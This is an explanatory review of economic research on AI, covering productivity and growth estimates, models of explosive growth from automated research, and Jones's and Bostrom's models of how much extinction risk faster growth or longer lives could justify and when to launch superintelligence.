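The 27 percent figure is still a reasonable measure of the gain that reaches customers in software development, the occupation with the best data. AI now speeds up the writing of code by far more than that, but Microsoft's engineers completed 24 percent more reviewed changes with agents, and the developers Demirer and colleagues studied released 30 percent more software.

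*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces the 27 percent saving in labour costs with a 175 percent rise in productivity, projected from experiments in which consultants, analysts and managers worked with models of different strength. Multiplying this by 19.9 percent of tasks and a labour share of 57 percent gives a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. But the calculation requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent, and a 175 percent rise in productivity cuts the labour cost of a task by 64 percent. Using 64 percent gives a gain of about 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out the share of these tasks where using AI is profitable. If that share is 50 percent, the gain falls to 3.6 percent, though it would be somewhat larger if customers buy more of the work as it gets cheaper.

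The most detailed recent version is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute. It calculates economic outcomes for 2030 from three sets of inputs.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
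| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Each input in the extreme scenario is at most four times its value in the modest scenario, but the rise in GDP is twenty times as large. GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because firms buy more equipment when it becomes more useful. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and unemployment is nearly 12 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out robotics, which could raise the figures, along with financial crises and catastrophic risks, which could lower them.

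Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) take a narrower approach in *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, estimating AI's effect on the whole economy through software engineering, the work AI has changed most. Multiplying software's share of GDP by the increase in its output suggests that the direct effect is small. If software makes up about 2 percent of GDP and AI raises the output of finished software by 30 percent, the result is a one-time rise in GDP of 0.6 percent. For a much larger gain, the extra software would have to make other industries more productive or speed up research.

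### How growth could become explosive

All these estimates describe a rise in the level of output that ends once firms have finished adopting AI. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to improve the process that makes the economy more productive. The usual starting point is an equation for research:

growth of technology = (research effort)^λ ÷ (technology)^β

The equation leaves out constants. λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. As long as people do the research, effort can grow only about as fast as the number of researchers, and growth stays modest because ideas keep getting harder to find.

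Now suppose that AI does all the research, that society spends a fixed share of its output on it, and that output rises in step with technology. Research effort is then proportional to technology itself, and the equation becomes:

growth of technology = (technology)^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, technology's growth rate rises by 41 percent each time technology doubles, so if the first doubling takes 20 years, the second takes 14, the third 10 and the fourth 7. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 68 years, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy or materials, would have to stop the acceleration first. If β is 1.5 instead, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, and growth slows toward zero even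 though AI does all the research.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described singularities of this kind in a 2017 paper. In such models, if AI does a share f of research tasks and can fairly easily stand in for the people who do the rest, growth accelerates when f × λ exceeds β. With the numbers above, that happens once AI does more than half the tasks. If only people can do some of the necessary steps, growth may never accelerate.

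Automating production can also accelerate growth. Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of workers to use them, so each extra machine adds less output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the case where this limit disappears because machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year, society reinvests 20 percent of that output, and 4 percent of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines, and with it the economy, grows by 2 percent a year (6 − 4). If technology then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 8 percent (12 − 4). With full automation, growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps improving, even slowly.

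Tom Davidson's 2023 model and a 2025 model by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues describe the path to such an economy in more detail. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with work on very capable AI that includes both models.

The newest models combine several feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

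Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic scenarios, in which faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. The two results differ because, in the Anthropic model, physical tasks hold research back and better research does not speed up automation in turn. Korinek and colleagues say their figure is therefore probably a lower bound.

It is still unclear whether the real values of λ and β allow an explosion. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* separates three feedback loops. It puts the chance that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for AI improving AI software, 65 percent for AI designing better chips, and 80 percent for AI helping to produce more chips. These figures are judgements, and nobody has yet measured the quantities behind them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*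 (2026) lists the condition for self-sustaining acceleration among the things economists still have to estimate, along with the return to research when growth is not steady. Existing estimates come from decades when people did the research and its quantity grew slowly, so they may be a poor guide if research effort rises a hundredfold in a few years.

### Tasks that stay slow

Many economists doubt that even extremely capable AI would make growth explode, because most production needs many different tasks and the slow ones, which Charles Jones calls weak links, hold back the rest. A drug company whose AI finds a promising molecule in an hour still has to wait years for clinical trial results.

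Suppose AI multiplies what the economy gets from some of its tasks by q, and those tasks make up a share *a* of the economy. If different tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use), then

output = 1 ÷ (a ÷ q + 1 − a)

where output starts at 1. Even if q is infinite, output rises only to 1 ÷ (1 − a). The limit is higher if the workers whom AI replaces move to the slow tasks and do them as well as the people already there.

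| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Output if other work stays the same | Output if replaced workers move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Unlimited software would thus make the country only 2 to 4 percent richer. But weak links do not rule out fast growth. If AI took over half of all tasks within ten years and did them without limit, output would double or quadruple, which means growth of 7 to 15 percent a year. Economists who stress bottlenecks and people who expect explosive growth therefore disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will take over, and how soon.

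The historical evidence favours slow change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that at any given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automation has helped mainly by shifting a growing share of tasks to machines. But this shift has taken decades, and a model that continues the pattern predicts modest effects. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites the model's predictions that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

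The same model predicts much faster growth if machines improve more quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, all machines improve as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Past automation is a weak guide here, since no earlier machine could do most kinds of office work, but there is also no precedent for AI taking over half the economy's tasks in ten years.

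AI could sometimes help people get around a slow step without speeding it up. For example, a car maker with better simulations can crash-test fewer real cars. The wait to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years seems harder to avoid. Some other delays, such as the wait for planning permission, exist because people want them.

Consumers also create bottlenecks if they respond to cheap automated goods by spending more on land or on care from another person, the shift that Baumol described. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth: AI automates work quickly across the whole economy; consumers keep spending on what it automates; someone buys the extra output and firms invest to produce it; AI speeds up research enormously; and AI does not cause cyberattacks that destroy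 much of the gain.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain of production to make the economy much richer, but a criminal with a superhuman programming system could do great damage by breaking only one, such as the financial system or the security of a virology laboratory.

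### What has sped up in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI speeding up the production of ideas. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will explode, but they think an explosion of capabilities is already under way. They link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics has few of the bottlenecks described above, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or permit, and anyone with the skill, or a suitable computer program, can check it.

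For the same reasons, mathematics is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. A theorem adds to GDP only when someone uses it to make something, which can take decades. In most sciences, having the idea is also a smaller part of the work than in mathematics. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials. Even if it finds several million candidates, researchers still have to make and test them.

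This delay should affect AI research less, since much of that work is writing software and running experiments on computers. But even in programming, much of the gain is lost before release. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, code changes rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents, but finished releases rose far less.

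In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million pieces of work at 718 firms and found one reason for the gap. After firms adopted agents, reviews of new code took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The quality of the code was therefore part of the problem, as well as its quantity. This review bottleneck may be temporary, because better models could write code that needs fewer corrections and could also review it themselves.

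AI developers face other slow steps besides writing code. Researchers must choose which experiments are worth running, and each large experiment needs scarce chips for days or weeks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists research taste, the ability to make such choices well, among the things its model does not yet include. If taste and chips are what limit progress, ten times as much code may produce only slightly better AI. If agents can also choose good experiments and get more out of each chip, the loop in which AI helps build better AI becomes much stronger.

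AI has greatly sped up proofs and programming, but it has sped up the production of finished software much less and has had no clear effect on national output. The bottleneck theory predicts this pattern for this stage, and models of explosive growth predict nearly the same one because their early years look ordinary. Even in the extreme Anthropic scenario, almost all of the change comes after 2027. A better test will be whether the gap between code written and software released narrows as AI models improve.

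### What economists, AI experts and the public expect

Leaders in the AI industry tend to forecast much faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as writing that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5 percent a much more reasonable baseline.

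Moll and Imas recommend forecasting how rich people will be and then working out the growth rate that implies. A country that becomes twice as rich in 15 years has grown by 4.7 percent a year, more than double the recent American rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The method is a useful check on casual forecasts, although a result that sounds absurd could still happen. Moll and Imas have also bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win even if growth were far above their own baseline, so winning would do little to confirm it.

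Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts and members of the public about AI's economic effects. They found that the experts' disagreement came more from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views about the pace of AI progress. Two experts who expect equally powerful AI in 2030 can therefore make very different growth forecasts, and another jump in capabilities would not by itself make their forecasts agree. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining for workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

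Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight kinds of mental work, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long someone who lost a job would need to find another. They put the median answers into their model instead of asking people for a growth rate. The result was close to their "substantial" scenario, with GDP about 8 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI and 4 percent fewer people in office and professional jobs. Few respondents can have much evidence about these inputs, and their answers varied widely, but the median answers imply a gain larger than Acemoglu's estimate and far short of explosive growth.

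## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

Weighing faster growth against a chance of extinction requires valuing lives in terms of consumption. Governments already do this with the value of a statistical life, which is roughly the most they will spend to prevent one expected death, for example by making a road safer. In the United States it is about $10 million. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used this value to calculate how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for very fast growth. Depending on the assumptions, the answer ranges from none to more than 90 percent. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), followed in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

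### A year of growth against a year of life

A 40-year-old may live another 40 years, so $10 million per life comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth about six years of consumption. Jones writes this ratio as v(c), because it depends on consumption, c.

In the simple version of the model, a planner who acts for everyone decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. When the planner switches the AI off, the growth and the danger both end, and the survivors stay at the level of consumption they have reached. Another year is worthwhile as long as

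δ × v(c) ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Population size and the weight the planner gives to the future make no difference, because they multiply both sides equally.

If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, it is worth starting when its yearly extinction risk is below 1.7 percent (10 ÷ 6). As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v, the value of life relative to consumption, rises. The planner stops using AI when v reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a risk of 1 percent a year, that limit is 10. At 2 percent it is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the planner never starts. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but nobody knows the true risk to within a factor of two, and in this example doubling the risk changes whether the planner starts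 at all.

How long the AI runs at a 1 percent risk depends on risk aversion, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

With γ = 1 (log utility), v(c) = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v(c) reaches 10 when ln c is 4, or when people consume 55 times as much as now, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. With an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the probability of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

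| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. For one person, the trade in the top row is like accepting a one-in-three chance of death in exchange for spending $2.2 million a year instead of $40,000 if they survive.

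### A ceiling on utility

The accepted risk falls so sharply between γ = 1 and γ = 2 because utility, the measure of how good a year of life is, then has an upper limit. Death counts as zero and the average American's life today as 6. With γ = 2 the formula is

utility = 7 − 1 ÷ c

so no amount of money can raise it above 7.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
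|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With γ = 1, a two-thirds chance of a utility of 10 gives an expected utility of about 6.7, which is better than a certain 6. With γ = 2, the same gamble is a two-thirds chance of 6.98, and the expected utility falls to about 4.7, because most of a very rich person's utility comes from being alive, which an average American already is.

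Growiec and Prettner (2025) report in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates of γ are above 1. They consider 1.5 realistic, as does the blogger harsimony (2024) in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. At 1.5, the planner in the simple model would run AI for eight years and accept a risk of 8 percent. But these estimates describe individuals, and Growiec and Prettner warn that they may not describe how humanity should treat a risk to its existence.

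### A single gamble

The simple model ignores health and assumes all the gains arrive at once. In Jones's richer version, the planner makes a single choice to adopt AI permanently or do without it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner gives each year about 2 percent less weight than the year before, partly because of those deaths and partly because the planner cares somewhat less about the future.

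With γ = 2, utility added up over all future years comes to 325 without AI and 341.7 if AI raises growth to 10 percent. The largest risk worth taking is therefore

1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9 percent

Infinite consumption, starting immediately, would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent. The table gives the working paper's cutoffs, plus a row for γ = 1.5 calculated from the same formula.

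| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics assumes a higher γ.

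The cutoffs depend on γ, so a quoted cutoff should be given with its γ. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of slides that summarises the published article, gives 33 percent for log utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. By the working paper's formula, "2% or less" is right for a γ of 3 but too low for a γ of 2.

People in the public debate put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If those odds refer to extinction, anyone with a γ of 2 or 3 should reject the risk if the only benefit is wealth, even infinite wealth.

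One objection is that the ceiling could rise. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited money buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because people have invented many new products since. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7 to 19 percent with γ = 2. Nobody knows how far new inventions could raise the ceiling, and people would still invent some of them without AI.

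The acceptable risk also depends on when the benefits arrive. In the model, 10 percent growth begins the day after the gamble, but Jones now expects the large benefits to arrive slowly. If fast growth began 20 years after the gamble, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 would fall from 4.9 to 2.3 percent.

### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9 to 29 percent. According to Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the paper, the planner is now weighing lives against lives instead of against consumption. Additional consumption is worth less the more people already have, but in this model a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting.

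If we leave growth aside and count each year for 2 percent less than the year before, the whole future counts as much as 50 full years (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate lowers that 2 percent to 1.5, which raises the total to 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015). A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 25 percent for the longer lives alone.

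If AI reduced the death rate by only a tenth and growth stayed at 2 percent, the acceptable risk with γ = 2 would be 5.2 percent, slightly more than for 10 percent growth with no gain in health. Medical gains are therefore a much stronger argument for faster AI progress than GDP growth is. But the argument requires that the dangerous system produces the cures. If a safer, more specialised AI could find most of them, only the remaining cures would count in favour of taking the risk.

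Halving the death rate is also an enormous change, since it doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. Because the birth rate stays the same, the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts every additional person as a gain. harsimony tried other ways of valuing population in a case where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The accepted risk was 52 percent when a population twice as large counted as twice as good, 36 percent when value rose with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent when value levelled off even faster.

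Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, a planner who discounts less accepts less risk, because more is at stake. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. At the lower discount rate, the future counts as 182 years without AI (1 ÷ 0.0055) and 2,000 years with it (1 ÷ 0.0005).

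The 91 percent figure depends heavily on permanently faster population growth. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births stays constant, nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles the length of life. The population then doubles once and stops growing, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. That is still very high, and many people would see it as a reason to doubt that a larger population makes up for an even chance of everyone dying.

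### Ordinary growth

Few economists expect growth of 10 percent a year, but the condition δ × v(c) ≤ g applies to any growth rate. If AI adds half a percentage point a year, the largest acceptable risk is 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.08 percent a year (one chance in 1,200). Over ten years, this adds up to about 0.8 percent. Risk aversion hardly affects this result, because v rises very little when growth is this slow.

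The same calculation works for forecasts of total productivity gains over ten years. If consumption rose by as much as productivity, the 0.66 percent gain Acemoglu forecasts would justify a total extinction risk of about 0.1 percent, and the 6.8 percent gain Aghion and Bunel forecast would justify a risk of about 1 percent.

These figures overstate the case for using AI, because the simple model assumes that the economy would otherwise not grow. Houlden adds growth of 2 percent a year from other sources. With γ just above 1, a yearly risk of 1 percent and AI growth of 10 percent, the planner then runs AI for 15 years instead of 37. In another case the planner stops using it altogether. AI is worth less to the planner because it now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and the people who benefit would have become rich anyway.

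With a discount rate of 2 percent and γ = 2, ordinary growth lowers the highest yearly extinction risk at which faster growth is worth starting. The limit falls from 1.7 to 0.6 percent for AI that brings 10 percent growth, and from 0.08 to 0.04 percent for AI that adds half a percentage point to growth. If adopting AI permanently raised growth by half a point, the acceptable one-time risk would be 3.4 percent with γ = 1, 0.8 percent with γ = 2 and 0.4 percent with γ = 3.

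The AI systems behind today's modest gains probably cannot cause extinction, which is a good reason to keep using current chatbots and coding agents. Because those gains come without that risk, they cannot justify building a more dangerous system. The riskier system would have to be justified by the growth it adds beyond what safer ones would deliver. Jones does think that great wealth and great danger are most likely to come together, since an AI capable of transforming research would also be capable of more harm.

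### What a life is worth

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious answer than Jones. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and an AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year, their planner accepts an extinction risk of only 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper says 0.0028 percent, but the table and the discussion give 0.28.)

Most of the gap comes from how life is valued. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, rather than matching what people pay for safety. Their results imply that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, and utility is already so close to its ceiling that growth can hardly make people better off. If a year of life were instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, and the rest of their example stayed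 the same, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent. Their figure of 0.28 percent is therefore weak evidence about what risk to accept, unless one thinks that people greatly undervalue their own safety.

Growiec and Prettner's paper is more useful on the timing of the danger. In Jones's one-time gamble, humanity is safe forever if it survives the first day. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is harmless at first and later causes certain extinction. Their planner accepts this if extinction is at least 196 years away, or about 63 years with Jones's price of life. These results depend almost entirely on discounting. At 3 percent a year, the planner gives people 196 years from now less than a three-hundredth of the weight of people today. Without discounting, the planner would not accept extinction at any date. If the danger instead keeps growing as people get richer, their planner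 with γ = 1.5 never adopts AI.

### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's planner considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. A selfish individual would see no difference, since both mean a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs.

The model treats them as equal because it assumes a fixed birth rate. If a tenth of the population dies, every later generation is also a tenth smaller, so the loss is one-tenth of the loss from extinction. In reality, the survivors could have more children and the population could recover. Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly write in *The Paradox of Doom* that reproduction can at least partly insure against individual deaths, but nothing can insure against extinction. They also find that awareness of extinction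 risk makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to prevent it.

Extinction would also end projects that outlast individuals, such as families, languages and sciences. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths should roughly halve the cutoffs based on consumption alone. This view matters at least as much for the cutoffs that include longer lives, which are high only if saving many separate lives can make up for risking all of them at once.

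Jones also leaves out safety research. If this research can reduce the danger, the planner has a third option, which is to wait and adopt AI later at a lower risk.

### Rich and poor

An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poor people should be more willing to take risks for growth, as Jones explains in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is v(c) = 7c − 1, which rises quickly with income. The table shows the largest yearly extinction risk that people at different levels of consumption should accept to start AI, if it raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year.

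| Yearly consumption | v, γ = 1 | Largest risk, γ = 1 | v, γ = 2 | Largest risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 1.9% | 2.5 | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 6.0 | 1.7% | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 1.5% | 13.0 | 0.8% |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 1.2% | 69.0 | 0.14% |

With γ = 2, someone who spends $20,000 a year should accept almost 30 times as much risk as someone who spends $400,000, a disagreement that a single cutoff for humanity does not show.

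However, the formula fails for the poorest people. With γ = 2, v is negative below one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that living on less is worse than death. People in the least developed countries live on about a fiftieth of the American average, and they plainly do not see their lives that way. Log utility avoids the problem at this level, giving them a v of 2.1 and an acceptable yearly risk of 4.8 percent.

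Poor people would also have to receive their share of the growth. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, where AI raises GDP by 32 percent but cuts labour's share of income from 60 to 45 percent, total labour income would be about 1 percent lower than without AI (1.32 × 45 ÷ 60 = 0.99). Unless governments redistributed some of the gains, the average person who lives on wages would have no economic reason to accept any risk of extinction.

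### Who takes the decision

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than a planner acting for everyone, to decide how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth. These leaders' careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk, and they may feel forced to act by their competitors. Jones told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to take such gambles than the average person.

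On income alone, the model predicts the opposite, because most of these people are very rich and with γ = 2 they should be the most cautious. They may have a lower γ or think the risk is small. They may also care about things the model leaves out, such as making discoveries, becoming famous, or building AI before someone they trust less does.

Jones points out that AI developers do not take into account the risks they impose on everyone else. A founder with γ close to 1 would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 35 percent for 10 percent growth, while a public with γ = 2 would accept at most 4.9 percent. If the risk fell between those two figures, the founder would go ahead even though the public would be better off without the AI.

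## Whether waiting is worth its cost

Jones's one-time gamble leaves out the option of adopting AI later. Each year of delay means a year without faster growth and better medicine, but safety research may make the eventual launch less dangerous. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as

fall in risk during the year × value of a successful launch > value lost by waiting the year

Suppose a successful launch is worth 1,000 units and each year of delay loses 20. If a year of research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 7 percent, waiting gains 30, which is more than it loses. If the following year would lower the risk only to 6 percent, waiting would gain just 10, so it is time to launch. The case for delay therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling. Delay doesn't help with a 30 percent risk that nobody knows how to reduce, though such a risk may be a reason never to launch.

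Developers could also slow down without stopping, which may delay AI less than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula in which the date of a milestone depends on both how fast resources grow and the share that goes into research. Suppose resources double every year, progress is proportional to the resources used, and the milestone is five years away at full speed. Halving the share then delays the milestone by only about a year, because half of next year's resources equals all of this year's. Such a slowdown would sacrifice little of AI's benefit, but it would also give safety researchers little extra time.

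### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures what is at stake in years of life. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count in a decision. These people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching at once lengthens the average life if

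(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 60). Jones's cutoffs for longer lives are lower than 97 percent mainly because he discounts the future and only doubles life expectancy.

Bostrom compares developing AI to having risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a cure for ageing everyone alive today will die too.

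The 97 percent figure comes from comparing launching now only with never launching, so he does not conclude that a risk that high is acceptable. Launching later, at a lower risk, may be better still, just as a patient who would rather have an operation than die may still wait for a better surgeon.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

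(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate in the model (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10 percent a year, for example from 50 to 45 percent, r is 0.105 and the best time to launch is at a risk of 19 percent. At that point, the lower risk from another year's research would add about 27 years to life expectancy, but people's chance of dying while they wait would take away the same amount.

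The table applies this formula to different rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Years to wait if risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 69% | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| 5% | 32% | 0 | 8.8 | 21 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 15 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

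The 97 percent limit applies only if waiting achieves nothing. The wait is longest when research makes AI safer at a moderate pace. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, most people would die before it made much difference. Nobody has measured the starting risk or how fast it falls, and the model assumes that progress never slows.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. Discounting future years favours a later launch, because the distant centuries that AI might add count for less than the decades people already expect. A better life after the launch favours an earlier one. The third is that extra years may be worth less the more of them a person has. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles the rest of their life or kills them at once. Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26 for this, taken from research in health economics. This is far below the 1 to 3 in Jones's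 tables because Bostrom's γ measures how quickly extra life loses value, while Jones's measures how quickly extra consumption does.

The next table, again calculated from Bostrom's formulas, shows results for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk at launch | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 19% | 9.4 |
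| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 11.3 |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 |
| Extra years lose value (γ = 0.26) | 21% | 8.4 |

These changes matter less than the death rate. If ordinary medicine cut deaths by nine-tenths, the first row's risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to under 2 percent, because fewer people would die during a longer wait. Bostrom discusses such a breakthrough as a variation but gives no probability for it. Someone who expects AI short of superintelligence to produce good treatments for ageing should favour a much longer delay than his main results suggest.

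The best launch date also varies by person. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left should want to launch at a risk of 48 percent, and someone with 60 years left at 13 percent. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that prioritizes the worst off would set an earlier date. It would also expose the young to a risk they would do better to postpone.

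### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow after some months or years, as the easy improvements run out. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI exists ("swift to harbor") and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely ("slow to berth").

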